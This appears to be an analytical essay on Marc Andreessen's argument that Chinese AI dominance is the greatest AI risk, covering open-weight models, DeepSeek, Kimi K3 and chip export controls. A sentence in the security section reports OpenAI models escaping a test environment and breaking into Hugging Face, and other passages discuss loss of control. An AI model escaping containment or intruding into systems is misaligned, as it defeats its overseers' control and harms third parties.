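# Marc Andreessen on China, the AI race and open source

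## The claim that the greatest AI risk is a Chinese victory

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer turned venture capitalist. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He writes essays and gives long interviews on technology and public life. He now also advises the President of the United States as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a June 2026 podcast from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Since 2023 he has argued that the greatest risk of AI is that China comes to dominate it, and that the United States and its allies should therefore build AI as fast as they can and spread it worldwide (the "China argument").

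An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and lets customers use the model only through its own service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Andreessen usually calls freely released models "open source AI", though most are, strictly speaking, open-weight, since developers seldom publish the training data as well. Frontier models are the most capable at a given time. Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring technology abroad, and in AI they mainly concern the advanced chips on which developers train and run their models.

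### The essay of June 2023

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, spends most of some 7,000 words dismissing other people's fears about AI. The China argument comes at the end, and it runs in five steps:

1. AI will not turn on people. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and because it is not alive it has no goals of its own.
2. China's government sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop", and makes no secret of it.
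3. That government means to spread its system abroad, wherever Chinese firms power 5G mobile networks, wherever China lends under its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and through consumer apps such as TikTok.
4. So the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance and the United States and the West do not.
5. So the West should adopt the strategy with which, he says, Ronald Reagan won the Cold War, "We win, they lose", and "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can".

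The first step, that AI is only a tool, matters more to the argument than it seems to. If it is true, the danger comes from whoever uses AI, and the worst case is the worst user. Earlier in the essay, Andreessen considers five commonly proposed risks and says four of them are not real. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and he counts hostile governments among the bad people. China is in effect that fifth risk at the scale of a great power. His two remedies for the fifth risk are to enforce existing criminal law and to use AI for defence, but the first is no use against a foreign state, so he needs a larger remedy for China.

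He closes with a plan in five points:

- Big AI companies should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but without achieving regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by large firms so that the rules keep competitors out.
- Startups should have the same freedom. They should face no government protection of their bigger rivals and receive no government assistance themselves.
- Open source AI should spread freely and compete with both, with no regulatory barriers whatsoever.
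- Governments and companies should work together to use AI defensively against its misuse, and also against malnutrition, disease and climate change.
- The private sector, the scientific establishment and governments should join forces to win "absolute global dominance" for American and Western AI, and he wants that dominance to reach, in the end, into China too.

Only the last point mentions China. The first three describe lightly regulated competition, which Andreessen would presumably favour even if China had no AI industry. The last point is also hard to reconcile with the second, since a government can't easily put its full power behind an industry while refusing to help its startups. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, proposed thwarting China's plans without enriching investors like Andreessen. Andreessen does not explain how American AI could become dominant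 inside China when, by his account, the government's first concern is to control its population.

### What dominance is for

Four months after setting out the plan, Andreessen (2023) argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that the economic, cultural and military strength of liberal democracies all comes from their technological strength. He wrote that technologically strong democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", while technologically weak ones "lose to their autocratic rivals, making everyone worse off". So when Andreessen wants liberal democracies to dominate AI, he is thinking of the wealth, cultural influence and weapons he expects to follow.

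The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, was generally hard on the manifesto but found nothing objectionable in this passage. Some variation of it has appeared in *Foreign Affairs* for a century, he wrote, "but it's definitely true". He was agreeing with a weaker claim than the one in the 2023 essay. In the manifesto Andreessen asks that America and its allies be "strong and not weak", while in the essay he asks for absolute dominance, even in the rival's home market. A reader could accept the whole passage from the manifesto and still think that parity, or a modest lead, would be enough.

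The manifesto also contains a reason to fear China less. Andreessen argues there that centralized planning is "doomed to fail" because the people at the centre never have the information that buyers and sellers have. By that reasoning, a party-run AI effort should lose largely on its own. His partial answer is that even under totalitarian regimes, incomes rise fast once the state lets people produce and trade a little more freely. That seems right about China, but it makes Chinese strength in AI largely a product of markets and private firms, which have little place in the China described in the essay's second step.

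Andreessen has continued to frame the rivalry with China as a cold war. On Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2023, he spoke of "this new cold war that we're in with China". In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Invest Like The Best's *The Battle For Tech Supremacy* titled a chapter of an interview with him "The New AI Cold War". In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), a February conversation with Cisco president Jeetu Patel, he described a "two horse race" between the United States and China over what eight billion people's AI will run on. He said that, because of how technology markets work, "somebody's going to win" in the long run.

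Andreessen qualified this claim. He told Patel that the race is between the United States and China if all the models are proprietary. With open source, there is a third possibility: neither country could become the platform, much as the free operating system Linux wiped out the profits of companies selling rival versions of Unix in the 1990s. He called the outcome "extraordinarily hard to predict".

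The Reagan analogy also overstates what Andreessen wants. The first Cold War ended when the Soviet state fell apart, and he does not call for that in China. Weeks after he published the essay, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked him about the stance of his firm, a16z, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Andreessen disclaimed any "absolutist" position, pointed out that China was still a trading partner, and said a16z simply has America's foreign policy. "They lose" seems to mean that China loses the world market for AI, and perhaps the influence that comes with it.

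### "A completely different conversation"

Andreessen also made the remark that bears most directly on his motives in the Rogan interview. He said he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington, according to *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023). In the first, the government hates the technology companies and wants to damage them. Once he brings up China, the same person wants American AI companies to succeed and beat the Chinese.

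So by mid-2023 Andreessen knew that the China argument won over hostile officials, and he was using it on them. The remark is only weak evidence that he doesn't believe the argument, because someone who had invented the threat for effect would be unwise to explain the effect to Rogan's audience. He also went on to say he hoped people would start thinking beyond America's borders. Thompson had raised the suspicion more directly the month before. He told Andreessen that the China passage felt like something that would "resonate in Washington", and asked whether it clashed with the essay's support for open source. Andreessen replied about open source and Chinese espionage but didn't address the comment about Washington.

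Andreessen has been open about his audience. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) quotes his reason for writing the essay, that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". His argument also fits his financial interests. His firm makes money if American AI companies grow quickly, and he has little to lose from a rupture with China because the firm never invested there "in a major way", partly because foreign investors can't rely on the courts. Other investors in that position say similar things. Fortune (2026) reported that Keith Rabois of Khosla Ventures told the Hill and Valley Forum in March 2026 that his firm would not consider investing in China because "we are in an existential AI race". Andreessen discounts what salaried AI-risk researchers say because of who pays them, and by that standard his own claims would be suspect too.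 His interests are better treated as a reason to check each step of his argument.

### Is population control the whole of it?

There is no serious dispute that the Chinese state wants AI for security purposes. Brookings notes that the country's military and security agencies have long sought to use it for both defence and offence. But one of the documents Andreessen links to as evidence, a translation of the Chinese government's 2017 national plan for AI, does not support his "full stop". The plan does give AI a part in maintaining social stability, but it devotes much more space to industrial policy, with targets for research, talent and manufacturing and the aim of leading the world by 2030.

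Later observers describe China as pursuing several aims in AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have together pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than having the most capable model. Even at the Hill and Valley Forum, where the audience is tough on China, a speaker quoted by Fortune complained that the Chinese treat AI as "something to implement for economic advantage" while American labs obsess over artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly everything. Andreessen told Patel in 2026 that DeepSeek was, as far as he could tell, a hedge fund's project that surprised the Chinese establishment. That does not fit well with his 2023 picture of the Communist Party developing the country's AI.

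Andreessen's argument would still work with a weaker version of this step, in which the Chinese government uses AI for control, among other things, and can pressure Chinese firms when it wants to.

Andreessen's weaker argument for the export step is the essay's line that apps like TikTok are "front ends" to a centralized "command and control AI", which he asserts without support. His stronger argument, made to Rogan and reported by Mollman, is that Chinese sellers tell a president or prime minister that "you'll be able to better control your population" with their equipment, and that many leaders like the sound of that. This is plausible, but it makes the buyers much of the cause. A ruler who wants to watch his citizens will still want to after an American victory. American dominance would stop him only if American firms refused to sell him such systems and nobody else stepped in, and Andreessen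 does not discuss whether American firms would refuse. A Chinese 5G network also does not commit a country to Chinese AI, since people can use American models over Chinese base stations.

### Lead in what, and for how long?

Andreessen uses "win" in at least two senses. In the essay he wants "global AI technological superiority", which means having the best models. By 2026 he mostly talks about whose models the world will use.

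If winning means superiority, the United States is ahead. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the lead of the American frontier labs in November 2026 at six to nine months, with roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. But the American labs have to renew a lead of months with each new release, and Andreessen doubts that it can last. In 2023 he told Thompson that Chinese espionage was so thorough that China probably got "nightly updates" from every American lab and would inevitably have state-of-the-art AI. In 2026 he said that, so far, China finds a way to do whatever the big American labs do, but in open source form. If he is right, winning cannot consist of superiority, at least not for long.

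A short lead could be decisive under special conditions. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives two reasons why some people who expect AI to transform humanity speak of a race. One is that AI out of human control could destroy humanity, so careful developers need to reach the dangerous point before careless ones. The other is that AI might improve itself in a feedback loop and pack millennia of progress into a few years, so whoever is ahead when the loop starts would stay ahead. Alexander suspects that many others repeat the word "race" without realizing what it implies. Andreessen rejects both reasons. He considers killer AI a superstition, and he told Thompson that the singularity, as such runaway progress is called, is a utopian dream with the same roots as the doomsayers' nightmare.

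The remaining concern is adoption, which Andreessen shares with Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration. Kahl told the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese dominance of the global "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips up to applications, is a major concern. Andreessen thinks one side must take the market because software platforms have tended to consolidate, but no vendor won in the case of Linux, which is his own example.

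Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, goes further and denies that there is a single thing to lead in. He is responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Bauschard grants that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. He then lists a dozen things a country might lead in, among them cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, energy and the use of AI in institutions, and notes that different countries might lead in different ones. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has its systems in more factories, hospitals and phones. Bauschard thinks the important question is whether a country has a specific advantage, such as cyberattacks that the other side can neither detect nor recover from, and whether it lasts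 beyond the next release. Andreessen names no such advantage. He would probably reply, as he did to Patel, that one platform takes the market over a long enough run. The fact that different countries lead in different areas in 2026 does not refute that forecast.

Bauschard also asks how China would react to the overwhelming American lead that Amodei wants. The question applies even more to Andreessen, who wants American dominance inside China itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Andreessen's essay describes the Chinese government's own plans but doesn't consider how it might respond to his.

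Talk of a race may also produce some of the evidence for it. Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) compares how the American government, Chinese state media and online forums in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1. Officials on each side interpreted the same Nvidia chips in opposite ways, as a sign either that American controls had leaked or that a blockade had failed. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, while engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu noticed that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Liu and Widder conclude that claims about a race justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. They go too far in saying that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", because a rivalry fuelled by its own rhetoric is still a rivalry, and both governments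 now spend as if they were in one. But their finding does make each side's effort weaker evidence of how much winning is worth.

### From a danger to the greatest danger

Even if Chinese dominance would be as bad as Andreessen thinks, he would have to compare it with other risks to show that it is the greatest. Instead, he argues that the other serious candidates are not real. His ranking therefore depends on that argument, and in particular on his claim that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a "category error", because a machine that is not alive cannot want anything.

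He does not hold to that consistently. When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said he would be alarmed if an AI started doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as hiring a hitman. No observation could correct a true category error, such as thinking that a number could be heavy. By naming an observation that would change his mind, he turned the first step into a prediction about how AI systems will behave, which may be right but needs evidence. The prediction also need not depend on whether AI is alive. Developers already train systems towards objectives, and a system can pursue an objective in ways its makers did not intend without being alive or wishing anyone harm.

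Amodei has a similar fear of China, but for different reasons. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he says that a Chinese lead is dangerous partly because Chinese projects would run risks of losing control of AI that American companies are working to prevent. Andreessen cannot use that reason because he has denied the risk. He does avoid the contradiction that Bauschard finds in Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes it will keep obeying the state that built it. But both men face Bauschard's underlying question of why we should assume that the winner will control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country powerful.

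Andreessen's answer, as far as he has one, is that AI will not become that powerful that quickly. On The a16z Show, he predicted that neither the optimists nor the doomsayers would get the world they expect, and that the result would be "a muddle through the middle thing". This forecast is reasonable, and it makes loss of control look less likely. It also makes Chinese AI look more like Chinese 5G, a comparison Andreessen makes himself. Chinese 5G was a serious commercial and security problem, but governments handled it country by country, and nobody won absolute global dominance.

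## Why he wants American AI models to be open

Andreessen says the greatest risk of AI is that China wins the race, yet he wants American companies to be free to publish their models' weights, which engineers in China can download too. He thinks that China already has the secrets, that developers everywhere will build on whatever models are free, and that models spread their makers' values to the people who use them.

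### Secrets that have already leaked

In March 2024 Andreessen argued publicly with Vinod Khosla, a fellow venture capitalist and an early investor in OpenAI, over whether advanced AI resembles the atomic bomb. Khosla had defended OpenAI's decision to publish less and less of its research. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* that Andreessen compared the security of American AI labs to Swiss cheese and declared that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized".

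Andreessen soon clarified that he did not want the government to intervene. He was arguing that if AI really is like the atomic bomb, its secrets need at least as much protection as those at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb and which Soviet spies infiltrated anyway. The AI labs have nothing close to that security, so on that premise the state should take them over at once. Khosla would presumably reject that conclusion, in which case he should give up the comparison with the bomb, which is a main reason for secrecy.

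Only the call for nationalization depended on the comparison. Andreessen believes unconditionally that the labs are leaky, as his remark to Thompson about "nightly updates" had shown the year before. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal the labs' work. Andreessen's co-founder Ben Horowitz goes further. He thinks secrecy was always a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals, according to the episode summary of a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026). The summary cites no leak, and employees' nationality is poor evidence of one.

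Even if the labs are as porous as Andreessen thinks, they could improve their security instead of publishing their models. Theft also gives a model to one government, which may keep it to itself, while a release gives it to every government, company and criminal at once. And Dan Wang estimates the American lead at six to nine months, which is hard to reconcile with nightly updates. Chinese intelligence may have secrets that it doesn't share with Chinese startups, but secrecy does seem to give the American labs some time.

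### What free models do to a market

Andreessen's commercial argument is stronger. He told Patel on The a16z Show that when a good open model appears, the price of that level of quality falls to the cost of running the open one, which can wipe out profits even if few customers switch. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a policy paper for a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) add that the next phase of competition will depend on who offers the best platform for building models. They expect startups and researchers to choose open models because they cost little and can be modified. They cite research estimating that a switch from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion.

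American labs would lose much of that money. Dean Ball, who works on policy at OpenAI and personally supports open models, calls them "inherently decelerationist" in a post that Interconnects' *Kimi K3* discusses. His worry is presumably that investors pay for enormous training runs because they expect profits, and will fund fewer if a free model that is nearly as good arrives a few months later. Andreessen accepts that low prices would be bad for the closed labs, but told Patel they would be good for everybody else. Yet his argument about China requires America to build as fast as it can, and the closed labs build most of the country's frontier models. He could reply that scarcity makes engineers inventive, a point he made to Patel about China's shortage of advanced chips, but that would be an odd argument from someone who wants the United States to go at full speed.

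### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

The first real test of these ideas came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. On 26 January Andreessen posted that it was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, described the alarm around the post, with DeepSeek's app at the top of the App Store and Nvidia's shares about to open more than 10% down. Investors had assumed that only a handful of companies could afford to develop the most advanced models.

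R1 supported Andreessen's case by showing that an open model could come close to the best closed ones and spread around the world in days. But it was also awkward for him, because the model was Chinese. DeepSeek had followed the example of Meta, which already published its Llama models, so a Chinese company was now benefiting from an American practice of openness.

DeepSeek released its model openly, whereas the Soviet Union did not publish the plans for Sputnik. Alex Rampell, another a16z partner, saw the difference. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), he wrote that opponents of open source had feared the Chinese would copy an American model, and that American companies were now rushing to copy a Chinese one. This is true, but it doesn't resolve the fear, because an open American model would help the Chinese in the same way.

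Rampell blamed the Biden administration, saying its executive order on AI had sought to bar open source as a threat to national security. But according to his colleagues Ramaswamy and Perault, the order warned of risks and asked for comments, after which a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. The administration later left open weights out of its export rule, and the proposals in Congress and California that most worried open developers failed. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that the uncertainty still "likely cast a shadow". It may have, but a simpler explanation is that the best American models are closed because their developers can charge for them. A Chinese lab that few foreigners know or trust has more to gain by giving its model away.

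By October 2025 Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, was calling open source "China's game right now". Nolan (2025) reported the remark from a Fortune conference in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*.

### How widely people use Chinese models

The figure a16z cites most often for the adoption of Chinese models is 80%, which comes from Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm. He was talking about the share of startups using open models that use Chinese ones, not the share of all startups. Ramaswamy and Perault correctly describe it as a share of "developers building with open source tools". If 20% to 30% of all startups use open models, then 16% to 24% use Chinese ones, which is still a lot of companies but a minority.

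Other measures have their own problems:

- **Traffic.** Ramaswamy and Perault write that open Chinese models reached as much as 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. They take this from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. OpenRouter doesn't see what people type into ChatGPT, so its traffic isn't "all AI usage", and 30% was a peak.
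- **Downloads.** Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads in January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. One company's servers may fetch the same file many times, and some people download a model and never use it.
- **American companies.** 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026), a Chinese-language news story, puts the Chinese share of the text that American companies generate through OpenRouter at nearly 60%. Companies that use such a service are often shopping for a low price, which is where Chinese models do best.

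Together these figures are good evidence that China leads in open models and that its share is rising, but they don't show that Chinese models account for most of the world's AI use.

That is compatible with Andreessen's claim, which is about what models the world will rely on in the long run. But his claim depends on today's choices being hard to reverse. OpenRouter's business suggests that many are easy to reverse, because its customers can switch models with little effort. Switching is harder for a company that has retrained a model on its own data and built products around it, but nobody seems to know how many companies have done this.

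### Values in the control layer

Price and adoption matter more to Andreessen because he thinks where an AI model comes from affects what it teaches people. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world" while attacking Americans who wanted to restrict what AI models may say. By 2025 he was applying the same idea to China. He expected people to reach schools, courts and doctors through AI, and he contrasted a world that runs on American open models with one that runs on Chinese software.

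Andreessen's argument for open models changed when he turned to China. In the American debate, he worried that a small group would fix everyone's values, and open models helped because anyone could alter them. In the contest with China, he counts on American models to spread what he described to Patel as the values "we're used to", so he now wants the models to keep their makers' values.

His evidence in 2026 was that Chinese developers publish their models' scores on tests of Marxism and Xi Jinping Thought, and that the models do very well. "I want my grandkids educated by the other kind of model," he told Patel. But a high score shows that a model knows the doctrine, and a good American model ought to pass the same tests.

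Better evidence comes from a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST. It found that several DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models used for comparison. The centre belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but its result fits what users noticed when they asked DeepSeek about the Tiananmen Square massacre. So the models do reflect some of the state's values, at least on subjects the state cares about. There is much less support here for a general influence that extends to how a model teaches arithmetic or writes software.

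Users can also retrain an open-weight model to change how it answers. Within a month of R1's release, the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid and published the result as R1 1776. This creates a difficulty for Andreessen, because the better retraining works, the less it matters whether an open model came from China. Origin matters a great deal if retraining works badly, but then users aren't as free to shape open models as advocates of those models claim.

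Retraining can probably remove some of a Chinese model's bias, but not all of it. Perplexity could remove the refusals because it knew which subjects to look for. Rampell worries that an adversary could tilt a model's answers slightly across millions of conversations, which would be harder to detect. Retraining also takes skill and hardware, especially for the largest models, and most people will use a model as it comes. Andreessen's claim about values is therefore most convincing for a Chinese app and weaker for Chinese weights on an American company's servers. His best argument for American open models may be that users such as a school system in Kenya would rather not have to retrain a model before using it.

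### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The dispute became a policy matter in July 2026, when the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) reports that the model came close to the best American ones at about a third of the price, and that demand was so heavy that Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new customers. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model so far.

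US officials had responded before the weights were released. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable model on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on the Chinese labs it had accused.

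Some researchers doubted the charge. Anthropic had restored public access to Fable only on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 about two weeks later. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said, according to 华侨网, that nobody could train a model of that class by distillation alone in so short a time. That is a good argument against distillation as the whole explanation, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers to refine a model it had mostly finished, or collected some before access was interrupted. If the charge is true, it also counts a little against Andreessen's "nightly updates" claim, because a lab that had stolen Fable's weights would not need to collect its answers through public access.

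Nearly 200 American startups and other organisations, including the startup incubator Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked the administration to adopt targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open models (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The signatories, who like their customers had an interest in cheap models, warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

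An industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, followed two days later, signed by a16z, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, among others. It called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and opposed sweeping restrictions on techniques that matter to AI innovation, presumably including distillation. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, and even OpenAI had joined.

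The two letters defend different things. An American company can want the right to publish its own weights and still welcome a US ban on its Chinese competitors. Casado made a similar distinction when he separated open source from "the Chinese AI situation". The distinction is sensible, since a rule aimed at Moonshot need not affect an American lab. But it is harder to maintain for a firm that has spent years citing Chinese open models as the reason to support American ones.

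a16z signed the industry letter, but that doesn't settle what Andreessen himself thinks about a ban. His own remarks from that February, about an earlier Kimi model, were more admiring than alarmed. He told Patel that it had 95% of the capability of the latest Claude at a fraction of the price. He was also relaxed about distillation. He said China was surely doing some of it, but so were American companies, and every AI model is in a sense a distillation of what other people have published. Those views are hard to square with sanctions for distillation. But the China argument, taken by itself, gives a government a fairly good reason to keep Chinese models out of American schools and courts.

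Washington could also respond to Chinese open models by building up American ones. In April, Ramaswamy and Perault had proposed ways to do that, including government purchasing, research grants and public computing for startups. This is the policy of Andreessen's firm, and it goes beyond his 2023 plan, which offered startups freedom but no government assistance.

### The security case against release

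If people misuse a closed model, its developer can block them or change the model. But nobody can recall an open model's weights after publication, and anyone who has them can train away the safeguards. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, says he has never wanted a ban on open ones. In a post for Anthropic, he asks for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He worries most about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years in the best case, as the crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines showed.

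Andreessen's general reply, from the 2023 essay, is to prosecute the criminals and use AI for defence. That works fairly well for fraud, and there is some evidence for it in cybersecurity. According to Weber and Renbarger, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, guardrails kept the closed American models from helping the defenders, and Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model. But Andreessen's reply depends on defenders moving about as fast as attackers, which Amodei doubts they can do in biology, and prosecuting someone after a pandemic would not undo the harm.

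His firm's more careful answer, from Ramaswamy and Perault, is that governments should look at "marginal risk", the harm that an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed ones. This is the right comparison, but its result changes with each generation of models. Under Biden, when models could do far less, the Commerce Department recommended not restricting open weights, and the export rule from the same period found only that the benefits "currently" outweighed the risks.

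Chinese releases strengthen Andreessen's case, because once Moonshot has published a model, an American company adds little danger by publishing one that is no better. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) pointed out that American regulators can't make Moonshot test its models before release. This argument doesn't cover an American model that is well ahead of every open one. If its developer publishes the weights, attackers get its abilities months earlier than they otherwise would, and defenders have that much less time to prepare.

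## What the argument implies for selling chips to China

Anyone, including people in China, can copy a published model for free. Advanced AI chips are physical goods in short supply, and an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones, so the US government has much more say over who gets them. The China argument doesn't settle how Washington should use that power. People who accept that America must win disagree about whether selling chips to China would help or hurt its chances.

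### Two policies from one premise

The case for withholding chips, the denial argument, goes like this:

1. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models and to run them for customers.
2. China can't make enough good chips of its own, and won't be able to for some years.
3. So when America withholds chips, Chinese developers have less computing power.
4. They then build weaker models, or build the same ones later, and serve fewer users.
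5. America can turn the time it gains into an advantage that lasts.

The case for selling, the spread argument, starts from how technology markets work:

1. The platform with the most users and developers usually wins, because each new one makes it more attractive to the next.
2. Developers who work on American chips write their software for those chips and find it costly to move.
3. Customers who can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, mostly from Huawei.
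4. Huawei uses the money and the experience to improve until it can compete everywhere.
5. So a ban gains America a few years at most and may cost it the world market.

The two sides disagree about how far behind China is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, but ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* disputes this. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, said Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by wiring more of them together, 384 in one system, but this uses up chips faster, so it works poorly if China is short of them.

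The third step of the spread argument is weaker when the customer is China, because Beijing wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington does. Andreessen gave some evidence of this in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), where he reported a "common understanding" in the United States that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek to build its next model only on Chinese chips, to get the country's chip industry going. If that is right, American sales would slow Huawei less than the argument assumes. Noah Smith also notes in *Scoring the Jensen Dwarkesh debate* that one kind of export control covers AI chips and another covers the machines that make chips. A ban on chips gives China a reason to build its own, but a ban on the machines makes that harder.

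Huang's own worry is about software. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek brought out a model on Huawei's chips first, according to *Dwarkesh Jensen case for chips China transcript* (2026). When Patel objected that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any maker's chips, Huang asked him to suppose that its developers had optimized it for Huawei's. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the worry is reasonable. If the most popular open models ran best on Huawei chips, a company in Brazil or Indonesia would have a reason to buy those chips.

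### China and everyone else

The spread argument is much stronger for the rest of the world. The Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule" in its final week. The rule put controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) objected that the rule's limits on about 150 "middle-tier" countries would give them an incentive to build on non-American systems.

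David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, made the same objection in *David Sacks* (2025), a conversation on a16z's podcast with Andreessen among the hosts. Sacks complained that the Biden administration had created demand for a "Huawei Belt and Road" by keeping chips from Gulf states that were longstanding allies. But he didn't apply the argument to China. In the transcript, StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he calls sales to the rest of the world an "easy question" and sales to China "nuanced", because China is an adversary and the chips have military uses.

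One can accept the spread argument abroad and the denial argument for China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants American companies to establish their AI systems around the world quickly, while they have the chance, and opposes large sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Chinese chipmakers have been keeping their output for the home market. If Chinese companies could buy American chips, Huawei would have more of its own to export, and these would compete with American chips in the countries Sacks wants to win over. This seems right while China is short of chips, but once Huawei can make plenty, it will export them whether or not Chinese companies can buy American ones.

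### What Andreessen has said

Andreessen does not appear to have taken a clear position on selling chips to China. He came closest in February 2026, when he described both arguments to Jeetu Patel on The a16z Show. He said some people want to deny China cutting-edge chips, while others reply that this would "motivate them more to create their own chip ecosystem". He added that China was "definitely" building one, with a national programme to catch up with America and then leapfrog it, and called that a "really, really, really big deal". He did not say what Washington should do. He spent longer on the objection to controls than on the case for them, which may mean he leans against them, but the evidence is thin.

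His forecast for the chip market is a problem for both arguments. In the 2026 outlook he said that China was "not there yet" on chips but working hard, and that AI chips would probably be "cheap and plentiful" within five years, because Nvidia's profits were drawing in competitors from everywhere. If so, the denial argument will eventually stop applying. But customers who can buy good, cheap AI chips from many companies will also find it easier to switch away from American chips, so the dependence that the spread argument relies on may not last either.

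His firm has said little more. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarizes what a16z wanted from the Trump administration, including federal leadership on AI rules, regulation of harmful uses instead of model development, and public computing resources for startups. It does not mention chip exports. In August 2025 a16z republished a ChinaTalk episode about chip sales, but only posed questions in its introduction. In its summary of Andreessen's June 2026 conversation at CSIS, a16z lists export controls among the topics but gives no view on them.

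Andreessen has said little about selling chips to China, which is a large gap for someone who considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. His 2023 essay doesn't settle the question. Its aim of American dominance inside China suggests selling there, but the Cold War strategy he admires included strict limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. He told Patel that a16z is "not really active in chips that much", which may be why he has said so little. But the AI companies it invests in need a lot of computing power, so the firm has an interest in who gets the chips.

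### The H20, the H200 and the rules

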